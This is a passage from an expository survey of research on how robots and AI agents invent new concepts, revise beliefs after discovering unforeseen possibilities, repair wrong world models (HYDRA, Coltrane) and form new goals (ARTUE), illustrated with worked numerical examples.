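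Liang, Kumar and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, on problems with more objects than the robot had seen in training. The robot solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates. In one domain, which resembles the light-switch puzzle, a machine starts only if the two sides of a balance hold equal numbers of blocks. The robot isn't told this, so it has to invent a predicate for "balanced", which it can build by counting blocks.

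An invented predicate is of little use if the robot cannot tell when it holds. In another domain, some blocks were too heavy to lift. Liang, Kumar and colleagues first made the light blocks look like wood and the heavy ones like metal. The vision-language model proposed the right predicates, IsWood and IsMetal, but could not reliably recognise the materials in the simulated images. Black and white blocks did not solve the problem, but green and red ones did. The model also failed to recognise when a jug was full, so the researchers had to supply that predicate themselves.

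*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with UniPred, a system that trains its classifiers on the robot's own data. A language model proposes only how each action affects a predicate: +1 if the action makes it true, −1 if the action makes it false, and 0 if the action does not change it. For example, "hand empty" gets −1 for picking something up and +1 for putting it down. A neural network then learns to detect a feature of the unlabelled images that changes in this pattern. If the pattern is wrong, the network's error tends to stay high, and the language model receives a score based on that error and proposes another pattern.

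Wang and colleagues gave the system 20 demonstrations of each of two jobs on a real robot: clearing and wiping a table, and retrieving objects from clutter. They then had it plan from camera images of arrangements it had not seen. They compared it with other systems, including Pix2Pred, the method in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which uses a vision-language model both to propose predicates and to judge whether they hold.

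| System | Correct plans, table | Correct plans, clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| Pix2Pred, with the right predicates and some correct judgments supplied | 73% | 87% |
| Pix2Pred, with the right predicates supplied | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o planning directly, with hand-written constraints | 11% | 30% |

Without help, Pix2Pred did not propose "hand empty" and could not learn a usable action model. But it scored low even when given the right predicates, so much of the difficulty lay in reading the images. In simulation, Wang and colleagues also had the language model complete the list of predicates and effects once, without using feedback from data to refine it. The robot then solved 25% of new tasks, compared with 94% for the full method.

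When UniPred controlled the physical robot, it earned 1 point for success on the first try, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. It averaged 0.78 on the table and 0.87 in clutter. A person choosing each action for the same robot averaged 0.87 and 0.95, so some of UniPred's failures came from the robot's perception and motor skills. Most of the others came from misjudging a predicate in a state unlike those in the demonstrations.

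An invented predicate does not have to match the one a person would choose. *SkillWrapper* (2025), in which a model invents predicates by comparing contrasting pairs of robot actions, counts a predicate as correct if it means the same as the target predicate or its opposite. "Gripper full" separates the same states as "gripper empty", and a planner can use either.

VisualPredicator attributes every change to the robot's own actions, which makes it hard to represent a jug that keeps filling while the robot does something else. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds a type of concept for such processes, with a starting condition, an effect and a delay. After one or two demonstrations and at most three rounds of practice, the system solved nearly all test problems in three simulated domains and over 80% in two others. In one of those two, which involved boiling water, it failed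 partly because its concept of spilling was incomplete. It had learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that water also spills when the jug under the tap is full.

Robots can also use a failure to decide which concept to look for. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra et al., 2026) describes a simulated robot that fails to pick up a hammer because the drawer is closed. It learns by trial and error to pull the drawer open, then searches for a predicate that explains when pulling is useful. With the new predicate, the robot could plan to open the drawer before its hands were full, and it succeeded 96% of the time on new problems with the drawer. A robot with the same pulling skill that used it only after a failure succeeded 1% of the time. The method's average success rate across all four simulated domains was 70%. It depends on people to choose training tasks that produce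 useful failures, and it assumes that the robot can tell which object caused each failure.

A language model's proposals may be wrong, so the robot can check each one before relying on it. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built HUME, a system that marks each new claim as true, false or unknown and plans actions to find out whether the unknown ones are true. When a real robot using HUME had to turn off a living-room light, it guessed which switch to use, pressed it and went to look. The light was still on, so the robot revised its guess and succeeded with the second switch. The instruction must name any concept HUME lacks, such as "zero-sugar" in a request for a drink. HUME can then find out which drink is sugar-free, but it does not yet form concepts that nobody has mentioned.

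### Inferring a missing variable from advice

Sometimes an agent cannot discover the missing concept from its own observations. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives the example of an agent that prescribes a drug. A senior pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent has no variable for the trait, so it has never recorded which patients carry it. However many patients it treated, it would see only that the drug sometimes does harm.

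Innes and Lascarides describe each state of the world by the values of a set of variables. The agent starts out aware of only some of these variables and only some of the available actions. An expert watches the agent and corrects it only if some minimum time has passed since the last correction, the agent is doing badly enough or taking too long, and a better action was available. The advice takes the form "in the last step, it would have been better to do a′ than a".

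This wording is deliberately vague about the state. The expert means the true state, with all its variables, while the agent at first takes the advice to be about the state as it sees it. Let s₀ be the state in which the agent acted, let s[X] be the part of a state s that the agent can describe, and let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent can safely conclude only that

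there is a state s with s[X] = s₀[X] and Q(s, a′) > Q(s, a).

In other words, a′ is better than a in at least one state that looks like this one. The agent also learns that a′ exists, if it did not already know.

Suppose two patients look identical to the agent. For the first, the expert says drug A would have been better than drug B, and for the second, that B would have been better than A. These statements cannot both be true of a single state, so if the expert is right both times, the patients must differ in some variable the agent lacks. The agent can infer from the contradiction that a variable is missing but not which one, so it still needs the expert to name it.

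Under these conditions, Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent eventually behaves almost as well as possible, whatever it was unaware of at the start. They assume that the expert knows the whole problem, cooperates and never makes a mistake, and that the agent and expert communicate in a formal language agreed in advance. A real pharmacologist might contradict herself when tired, and an agent that trusted her completely would then search for a variable that did not exist.

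### How beliefs should change

After such a discovery, the agent has to fit a new possibility into its existing beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, does not cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already represents. Suppose a robot finds a room dark and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a failed bulb and 0.4 to a switch being off. If it then learns that power cuts exist, Bayes' rule does not determine what probability the robot should give to a power cut.

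In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that the old probabilities should shrink in proportion. If the new possibility receives probability r, each old probability p becomes (1 − r)p. With r = 0.1, the probability of the failed bulb drops from 0.6 to 0.54 and that of the switch from 0.4 to 0.36, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary updating, which removes possibilities the evidence has ruled out and scales up the rest.

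Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. The central idea is that hearing of a new possibility should not change how someone ranks bets that concern only the old ones. For example, a person who would rather bet on the bulb than on the switch has no obvious reason to reverse that preference on hearing that power cuts exist. The rule does not determine r, so the 0.1 must come from another source.

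The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can favour one old hypothesis over another. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working. He suspects an affair. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for him, which had not occurred to him. This should raise the probability of an innocent friendship relative to that of an affair.

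Suppose that before that evening he gave an affair a probability of 0.2 and an innocent friendship 0.8. He thought such a secret visit had a probability of 0.3 if there was an affair and 0.05 if there was not. Multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.04, so after seeing the visit he believes in an affair with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6. If the idea of a party raises the probability of a secret visit between innocent friends from 0.05 to 0.15, the products become 0.06 and 0.12, and the probability of an affair falls to one third.

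A defender of the rule can reply that the original beliefs, 0.2 and 0.8, kept their ratio, and that the man changed his view of what the evidence meant, which the rule does not cover. On this view, an agent should add the new possibility to the beliefs it had before the evidence and then go through the evidence again. This is sensible, but it limits the rule's practical use, because a robot that had stored only its latest probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, could not do it. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that keeping the ratios is reasonable under its advocates' assumptions but is not a general requirement of rationality.

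Anna Mahtani, another philosopher, raises a different problem. In her example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side of such coins always shows a lion, so the onlooker gives heads, tails and "lion face up" a probability of 0.5 each. The onlooker then learns that some of these coins have a different picture on the tails side. If heads and tails keep their ratio, "lion" must become less likely than heads. If heads and "lion" keep theirs, and the other picture receives 0.1, heads falls to 0.45, which is wrong for a fair coin.

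One reply is to apply the rule only to a basic set of descriptions, here heads and tails. This requires deciding which descriptions are basic, and Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction gives the right answer in every case. So if a robot invents its own predicates, its beliefs after a discovery can depend on which predicates it happened to have first.

Another option is to reserve some probability in advance for possibilities not yet conceived. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and assign a probability to doing so. A robot that had reserved 0.1 for "some other cause" could give that 0.1 to power cuts without changing the probabilities of the bulb and the switch. It would then have nothing left for the next surprise unless it set aside a new reserve.

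Discarding all earlier beliefs after a discovery would avoid these disputes, but the agent would lose useful information. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), Innes and Lascarides compare agents that keep their earlier beliefs with agents that do not, in decision problems with more than two million states. They found that an agent learned faster if it kept what it had already learned about which variables affect which. Such beliefs can be useful even if the ratios between them are not exactly right.

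### Several concepts for the same observations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone do not determine which concept to use for prediction. An object is *grue* if people examine it before 2100 and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the former implies that an emerald first examined in 2101 will be green, and the latter that it will be blue.

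Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss the word, because which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen, and would think that "green" was the artificial word. Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. A predicate that a robot has just invented has no such record of its own.

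The number of rival concepts grows quickly with the number of features. Four yes-or-no features distinguish 16 kinds of situation, and a concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a robot has seen examples of six kinds and knows whether each belongs, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 concepts still fit. Exactly half of these include any given kind the robot has not seen, so it cannot predict whether that kind belongs unless it prefers some concepts to others for a reason that is not in the data.

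Robot designers often build in a preference for simplicity, as Liang, Kumar and colleagues do in VisualPredicator. In their coffee example, the kettle was in the machine and full of coffee every time the robot poured successfully. An older method keeps every condition that held in all the successes, so the robot would put the kettle back in the machine before filling each additional cup. VisualPredicator looks for the shortest precondition that separates successes from failures. It keeps "kettle has coffee" and drops "kettle in machine", because a kettle can be in the machine and still be empty.

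But which precondition is shortest depends on the available predicates, just as "green" is simple only in a language that has a word for it. Vision-language models probably help here because they learned from human writing, and so tend to propose distinctions that people have found useful. They are less likely to help with a distinction that people have never needed to make.

A robot can sometimes create the observation that distinguishes two concepts. In *Recover, Discover, Plan*, the robot pulled open the drawer to reach the hammer, and two predicates explained its success equally well: "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer". Li, Mishra and colleagues therefore had the simulator produce open drawers without a hammer and cases in which the robot opened the drawer for other objects. Only "the drawer is open" fits all these cases. Predicates learned without the extra cases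 reduced the success rate by 10% to 36% in the first stage of training.

This works if the robot, or its simulator, can produce the deciding case. No experiment before 2100 can separate "green" from "grue", and a car should not cause collisions to learn who crosses roads. The recordings from Tempe fit both "pedestrians may cross in mid-block" and "people pushing bicycles may cross North Mill Avenue in the evening". Uber's engineers could choose the broader concept because they already knew a lot about pedestrians. A car with only those recordings would have needed to see other people cross other streets.

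## Repairing the model of how the world behaves

An agent can have every concept it needs and still predict the wrong outcome. For example, an agent playing a game with a slingshot may know about birds, targets and gravity but use an outdated value for gravity, so every shot falls short. Planning again does not help, because the agent uses the same wrong value for the next shot. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues point out in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* that the usual remedies for a failed plan, making a new plan or patching the old one, assume that the agent's model is still accurate apart from small errors. If the world itself has changed, these remedies fail repeatedly.

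To repair the model, the agent takes its record of what it did and what followed, and runs the same actions through the model. If the predictions differ from the record by more than noise would explain, it tries small changes to the model and reruns the recorded actions with each one. It looks for the changed model M′ that minimises

E(M′) + λ · k

where E(M′) is the average error of M′ on the record, k is the number of changes made to the old model, and λ sets how much error the agent will accept to avoid one more change. The agent then plans with M′ and goes on comparing predictions with observations.

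### Three missed shots

Suppose that in the agent's model, birds leave the slingshot at a speed v of 24 metres per second and gravity g is 10 metres per second squared. If air resistance is negligible, a bird launched at an angle θ lands on level ground at a distance of v² sin(2θ) / g. The agent fires at 15°, 30° and 45°, and all three birds fall short.

| Model | 15° | 30° | 45° | Average error |
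|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed landing distance (m) | 20.0 | 34.6 | 40.0 | |
| No change (g = 10, v = 24) | 28.8 | 49.9 | 57.6 | 13.9 |
| Gravity raised to 12 | 24.0 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 6.3 |
| Gravity raised to 14.4 | 20.0 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Launch speed cut to 22 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 6.6 |
| Launch speed cut to 20 | 20.0 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 0 |

All three birds covered 69% of the predicted distance, which is what stronger gravity would produce. The 45° shot alone would also fit a rule that every bird lands 17.6 metres short, but the other two landed only about 9 and 15 metres short.

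A weaker slingshot would produce the same path as stronger gravity, and further shots cannot show which explanation is right. A bird launched at angle θ and speed v has height x tan θ − g x² / (2v² cos² θ) at horizontal distance x, so its path depends on gravity g and launch speed only through the ratio g/v². Both repairs that fit give a ratio of 0.025, so they predict the same path at every angle.

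### Searching over changes to the model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, a planning system that carries out such repairs automatically. Its designers write its world model in PDDL+, a planning language that covers the agent's actions, sudden events such as a collision, and continuous processes such as a bird's flight. After each round of a game, HYDRA computes an inconsistency score

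C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖oᵢ − pᵢ‖

where n is the number of states in the record, oᵢ is the i-th observed state and pᵢ the i-th predicted one. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight, because small errors accumulate over time.

If C rises above a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair to the model. Each basic change raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed amount. The search begins with the unchanged model and repeatedly extends the most promising repair by one change, judging repairs by their inconsistency score and their length. It stops when C falls below the threshold. The designers choose the threshold, the numbers that HYDRA may change and the size of each change.

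One test used a simulated cart that must move to keep a pole upright. After seven rounds, the cart became ten times as heavy. Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair, and with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to nearly 100% in as few as six rounds. The network's score fell to about 20%, and even when it went on learning, it needed 300 rounds to reach about 40%. In one run, HYDRA repaired its model by adding 9 to a cart mass of 1, which is exactly right. The search for a repair took 19 seconds on average when it could change several numbers together, and 1.3 seconds when it could change only one.

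HYDRA had an advantage here because its designers had included the cart's mass among the numbers it could change. Adapting was harder when gravity increased in Science Birds, a version of the video game Angry Birds. HYDRA recovered by the 28th of 30 rounds, but the time it took to find a good repair varied a lot over the five trials. Its model of this game is rough, and it sometimes failed levels even before the change.

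Repairing its model can also help an agent take advantage of a change that makes its task easier. In Polycraft, a variant of Minecraft, the agent has to gather materials and build a pogo stick as efficiently as possible. When trees began to yield two, three or five times as many logs, HYDRA corrected its model after one round and could then plan to cut fewer trees. An agent that revised its model only after a failure would have kept cutting more trees than it needed.

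HYDRA assumes that only one thing changes, that it changes between rounds, and that the change lasts. It also cannot add a rule to its model, so if the pole were attracted to nearby blocks, HYDRA could adjust masses and forces but could not represent the attraction.

### Keeping several explanations at once

HYDRA's search returns one repair, while Coltrane keeps several possible repairs and weighs them against each other. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025, *Coltrane*) designed the system to characterise a change from few observations. According to Holder and colleagues, it looks for minimal changes to its model, and its developers tested it on Monopoly and on VizDoom, which is based on the shooting game Doom. An earlier paper, *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, explains the method in detail.

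Coltrane stores its knowledge in layers of probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so can assign a probability to what the agent observes. For dice, one layer holds the individual rolls, the next holds the probability of each number, and the one above that holds the kinds of dice there could be. If someone rolls an 8 with a single die, Coltrane can immediately reject the standard die. If the die is loaded towards low numbers, Coltrane has to collect rolls until a statistical test shows that a fair die is very unlikely.

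Coltrane then writes new hypotheses, each a small edit to an old one. Suppose the price of Boardwalk, the most expensive property, has doubled. The rents on Boardwalk may have doubled too, the purchase price of every property of that colour may have doubled while the rents stayed the same, or only this one price may have changed. Coltrane keeps all three hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities as the game goes on. It plans its moves by simulating how the game might continue given its current beliefs. When the layout of the board changes, it sometimes has to keep thousands of rival hypotheses.

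Loyall and colleagues tested the 2022 version of Coltrane on 11 changes to Monopoly. For each change, they ran 100 games with novelty detection on and 100 with it off. These are five of the results.

| Change | Games until Coltrane characterised it | Wins in 100, detection off | Wins in 100, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and earn ten times the rent | 2 | 43 | 64 |
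| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| Rents rise on Indiana Avenue | 2 | 34 | 45 |
| Dice are loaded | 25 | 52 | 50 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 2 | 45 | 40 |

Over all 11 changes, Coltrane won 545 games with detection on and 484 with it off. The difference was statistically significant for only the first two changes in the table when each change was tested separately. Independent evaluators then introduced changes that the developers did not know about. Coltrane won 52% of its four-player games after these changes, compared with 50% before, even though its opponents were written to handle them.

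A correct repair may do little to improve performance. Coltrane identified the swap of Boardwalk and Park Place within two games but won no more often, presumably because the best strategy hardly depends on which of the two comes first. Holder and colleagues report a similar result for the SAIL-ON programme as a whole. Its agents learned to characterise changes, but this did not significantly improve their ability to adapt.

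Considering too many explanations can hurt performance. In one of their own tests in Polycraft, Coltrane's developers changed the material of the arena's outer walls, which has no bearing on how to build a pogo stick. Coltrane detected the change every time but scored zero. Loyall and colleagues suspect that its planner ran out of time because there were so many unfamiliar blocks to form hypotheses about.

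### Learning a replacement skill

Coltrane also scored zero when wooden fences surrounded the trees in Polycraft. If an agent's model contains no action for getting past a fence, correcting the numbers in the model won't help, and the agent has to find a new action.

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) handle such cases with an architecture that combines a planner with reinforcement learning. According to Holder and colleagues, it also includes counterfactual reasoning and computer vision, and it begins to adapt when an observation violates one of the planner's expectations. Its developers tested it in Polycraft too.

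In the fence case, the agent's plan includes walking to a tree, and this step fails. If the planner finds no other route, the agent works out which states would let the rest of the plan continue, such as any state in which it is standing beside a tree. It then tries out actions until it learns a way to reach one of these states, perhaps by breaking a piece of the fence. It stores what it learns as a new skill, which the planner can use like any other action.

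Reinforcement learning typically takes millions of attempts, according to Holder and colleagues, which is too many for an agent that must adapt quickly. Here the agent has to learn only the missing step, and it can use what it already knows to guide the search, for instance by trying its tools on the unfamiliar object first. But a skill that works is weaker evidence of understanding than a corrected model. An agent that gets through a fence with a gap on the left may have learned only to go left, and it will then fail when the gap is on the right. Such an error is also harder to spot, because an engineer cannot read a skill stored in the weights of a neural network as they would a correction like "add 9 to the mass of the cart".

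### World models written as code

A language model can write a world model as an ordinary program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent runs the program on its recorded experience, shows the language model the cases the program got wrong, and asks for a revised version. The revision can change any line, so in the slingshot game the language model could add a headwind even if no designer had listed wind as something that might change.

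This freedom makes it easier to fit the record without learning anything. A program with the three lines "at 15° land at 20.0", "at 30° land at 34.6" and "at 45° land at 40.0" reproduces the missed shots perfectly but makes no prediction for 20°. The agent therefore needs to penalize complicated programs or hold back some recorded cases for testing.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses a language model to help build a probabilistic model for each situation as it arises. In one experiment, participants wrote commentaries that raised new considerations, so the model needed additional variables and dependencies. For example, a remark that a competitor had slept badly might call for a variable for tiredness. These probabilistic models matched human judgments much better than language models alone did. This is evidence that such a system can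 extend a model sensibly, but the comparison measured agreement with people, who can be wrong, rather than accuracy in predicting what happens.

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) addresses cases where several programs fit the same examples. The method generates 32 candidate programs and treats those that give the same outputs on new inputs as a single hypothesis. Where the remaining hypotheses disagree, a language model predicts the correct output, and the method eliminates the programs that give a different one. If the language model is not confident, the system can ask the user. An agent repairing a world model could choose among rival repairs in the same way, and it would often have better evidence than a language model's prediction, because it could act and see what happened.

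Many language-model agents have no separate world model to repair, and their assumptions about the environment are visible only in their actions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. A program called AGNI alters the environment so that a previously successful strategy fails but the task can still be done. The changes reduced performance substantially across models, and agents that were good at the original tasks were not reliably good at adapting. The agents that succeeded noticed the change, diagnosed it and then revised their strategy. Further training on altered tasks improved the results. Rewarding the agents for intermediate steps changed their behaviour but did little to make them more successful.

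### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

An agent that has noticed a change can still diagnose it wrongly. Suppose gravity in the slingshot game has risen to 14.4, but the agent has instead cut the launch speed in its model to 20. HYDRA would be likely to make this mistake with its settings for Science Birds, because its search favours short repairs. It changes gravity in steps of 0.1 and the bird's velocity in steps of 1, so in this example it would need 44 steps to correct gravity and only four to cut the launch speed. Which repair is shorter here depends on step sizes that a designer picked for other reasons.

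The agent now hits every stationary target, and nothing in its results suggests a problem. HYDRA's inconsistency score for Science Birds would not reveal the error either. It compares which pigs (the game's targets) survive and how high each bird flies, and both repairs give the same maximum height, v² sin² θ / (2g).

Then the agent meets a target on a moving platform. A bird launched at 45° stays in the air for 2v sin θ / g seconds, which is 2.4 seconds in the real game but 2.8 in the agent's model. If the platform moves at 3 metres per second, the agent aims about 1.4 metres too far ahead. It would also misjudge how fast a block falls when a bird knocks it off a tower, since its model still has the old gravity.

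Mohan and colleagues found that when the agent's pushes in the cart game became four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair based on a single round, then corrected it using evidence from later rounds. It could do this because the error kept affecting the game. An error that doesn't affect the current task produces no such evidence and can stay in the model until the task changes. The HYDRA paper therefore doesn't guarantee that a repaired model is correct. Some other methods for learning action models do offer such a guarantee, but are less flexible.

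When an agent compares fewer predicted states with observed ones, more wrong repairs will fit. Chao and colleagues adapted HYDRA to military simulators in which several aircraft act at once and actions do not start at fixed times. They could not match the plan's intermediate states with the simulation's, so they compared only the final states. This avoids false alarms over timing but discards the kind of evidence that would distinguish stronger gravity from a weaker slingshot.

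An agent can also recover without repairing its model. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower of two pigs topples a tower of blocks, which then shields the other pig from any further shot. HYDRA's second strategy for such cases is to move the first target to the end of its list. With this strategy it shot the upper pig first and won about half the time, whereas without it HYDRA kept losing. But its model still did not include the collapse, so it could not have predicted the same problem in a level arranged differently.

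### Experiments that separate rival repairs

The agent with two explanations for its missed shots could test them by dropping a bird from 5 metres instead of firing it. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, whatever the slingshot does. The bird lands after 1.00 second if gravity is still 10 and after 0.83 seconds if it is 14.4. An agent that can time the fall to within a few hundredths of a second can tell which explanation is right.

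The value of an experiment e can be expressed as the uncertainty it is expected to remove,

I(e) = H − Σ p(o | e) H(o, e)

where H is the agent's present uncertainty about which repair is right, in bits, p(o | e) is the probability of outcome o, and H(o, e) is the uncertainty that would remain after that outcome. Two equally probable repairs give an uncertainty of 1 bit. Dropping the bird removes all of it, while a fourth shot at a stationary target removes none, however carefully the agent measures where the bird lands. With eight equally probable repairs, an experiment that divides them four against four removes 1 bit, and one that tests a single repair against the other seven removes only 0.54 bits on average.

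Mohan and colleagues mention a robot that drifts off course, possibly because of an unfamiliar floor surface, worn wheels or a weak motor. On one floor, all three could produce the same drift. If the robot drives into a room with a familiar floor and the drift stops, the surface probably caused it. If the drift continues, the robot still has to determine whether the cause is the wheels or the motor, for instance by lifting the wheels off the ground and measuring how fast they turn.

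The systems described above do little of this. HYDRA responds to unknown objects in fixed ways, firing a bird at them in Science Birds and picking them up in Polycraft. These actions may reveal something, but HYDRA does not choose them by comparing the predictions of rival repairs. In Coltrane's Monopoly, the rent on Boardwalk and the price of Park Place, the other property of that colour, would distinguish between the three explanations of Boardwalk's new price. But the developers let Coltrane see only what happened during play, so it had to wait for players to land on those properties. Other researchers let an agent ask questions about its model, such as whether some fact is a precondition of an action. This is fast and safe, but it requires a source that already knows how the world has changed.

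Experiments can also use up resources the agent needs for its task. The Science Birds level with the tower provides only two birds for two pigs, so an agent that uses one bird to measure gravity loses the level. Both repairs lead to the same shot at every stationary target, so the agent can put off the experiment until a moving platform appears, provided that it has kept both repairs. An agent that kept only the first repair that fit would have no reason to run the experiment.

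## How a system creates a goal it was not given

Even an agent with an accurate world model needs a goal to choose between actions. Suppose a program controls a ship, and its only goal is to carry cargo to a port. On the way, a storm builds and another vessel starts to sink nearby. The program may predict both events correctly and still sail on, because neither affects its goal.

*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes the ability of an agent to change its own goals as useful when no operator is always in contact to supply new ones and the designers cannot write a complete function from situations to goals for the agent to consult. An example is an underwater vehicle that spends weeks out of contact in waters its designers could not fully describe.

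### Four meanings of "new goal"

Researchers use the phrase "new goal" for achievements that differ a lot in difficulty.

| Kind of goal | What the agent does | Example on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Picks a complete goal from a list | "Return to home port" |
| Template | Fills in the blanks of a goal type | "Shelter [vessel]" becomes "shelter ship 1" |
| Combined | Joins known conditions in a way no designer listed | "Ship 1 is sheltered and has the crew of ship 2 on board" |
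| New-concept | States a condition using a concept it has learned | After learning that ice on deck can capsize a ship: "ship 1 is free of heavy ice" |

A system can easily produce goals that nobody listed. An agent that describes its world with ten yes-or-no facts can require each fact to be true or false, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible goals. Learning an eleventh fact adds another 118,098. Almost all of these are pointless, so the agent needs a reason to pursue one of them, and the systems below differ mainly in where that reason comes from.

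### Goal-driven autonomy and ARTUE

One possible reason is that something has gone unexpectedly. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) on this idea. They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator in which US Navy officers practise hunting submarines. In one scenario, ARTUE begins with the goal of identifying nearby ships, and a submarine it does not know about attacks. It responds in four steps:

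1. **Discrepancy detection.** ARTUE finds that a ship has suffered damage that its planner did not predict.
2. **Explanation.** ARTUE looks for assumptions about things it cannot see that would account for the difference. A hidden submarine would explain the damage.
3. **Goal formulation.** ARTUE applies rules, called principles, that link situations to goals. A principle about hostile submarines produces the goal of finding and destroying this one.
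4. **Goal management.** Each goal has an intensity, a number that represents its importance. ARTUE compares the new goal with the ones it already has and passes one of them to the planner.

Many surprises call for a new plan but not a new goal. In *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009), a helicopter flies out to identify a ship but misses it because the ship has turned around. The helicopter needs a new route, but its goal stays the same. An agent may also change a goal it already has, for example by delivering its cargo to a nearer port. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) treats forming a goal and changing one as two cases of the same operation. Notation developed from this work writes the operation as β(s, g) = g′, where s is the current situation, g is the earlier goal, if any,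 and g′ is the resulting goal.

In the other test scenarios, a storm and a sinking ship interrupt a cargo run, and a submarine lays mines while ARTUE hunts it. Molineaux and colleagues found that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) later used two simulators to compare ARTUE with a planner that never revised its plan and one that replanned after every discrepancy. ARTUE did better than both when the scenario required reasoning about unseen objects or offered an opportunity outside the original mission. Replanning alone does not lead a planner to pursue such an opportunity, because its goal stays the same.

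ARTUE forms goals from templates. Experts wrote the principles and the types of goal in advance, and ARTUE works out which vessel a goal applies to and when to adopt it. It forms no goal in a situation that no principle covers.

### Learning when to adopt a goal

Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, replaced ARTUE's principles with knowledge that the agent acquires from an expert. Their version, T-ARTUE, stores cases. Each case records a situation, the discrepancy, its explanation and the goal the expert recommended. When a new discrepancy arises, T-ARTUE looks for the most similar case and adopts its goal, with some allowance for how important that goal is. The basic similarity is

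sim = (total weight of the case's facts that also hold now) / (total weight of all the case's facts)

A case contains 40 to 70 facts, but usually only one to five matter. At first, all facts have the same weight, so in a case with 50 facts, signs of a storm count for 2% of the similarity, the same as the position of a helicopter. After several cases with the same goal, T-ARTUE looks for facts they have in common and prompts the expert to confirm a rule such as "if there are signs of a storm, shelter ship 1". If the expert agrees, T-ARTUE adjusts the weights to match the rule. The expert can also review and correct T-ARTUE's decisions after a trial.

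Powell and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program and trained T-ARTUE on 30 trials of each of two scenarios, a submarine hunt and a storm. They repeated this process ten times. T-ARTUE reached 90% of the performance of ARTUE with its hand-written principles after 5 trials of the submarine hunt and 15 of the storm. It asked an average of 27 questions in the submarine hunt and 11 in the storm.

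T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically when the expert only answered its questions and never criticised its past decisions. The system is less likely to ask a question when the current situation closely resembles a stored case, so it tends to repeat its mistake if it has learned the wrong goal for that case.

### Replacing goals with costs

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that an agent does not need a separate component for forming goals. Their alternative gives the agent a single permanent goal, to keep its costs low, and a planner that considers many ways the world might be. This method, hindsight optimisation, rates each action a by

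Q(a) = (1/N) Σ [cᵢ(a) + Vᵢ(a)]

where N is the number of imagined worlds, cᵢ(a) is the immediate cost of the action in world i, and Vᵢ(a) is the cost of the best plan that could follow it there, up to a fixed number of steps. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q.

In one simulation, a Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 for moving the Navy ship, 20 if a submarine damages a cargo ship and 80 if it destroys one. Suppose the planner generates 30 possible worlds, and in three of them a submarine will damage a cargo ship unless the Navy ship moves closer. The average penalty for staying is 3 × 20 / 30 = 2, and the penalty for moving is 1, so the ship moves. If a submarine would damage the cargo ship in only one world, the average penalty for staying is 0.67, so the ship stays. An observer might say that the ship had adopted the goal of protecting that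 cargo ship when it moved, but nothing in the program represents such a goal.

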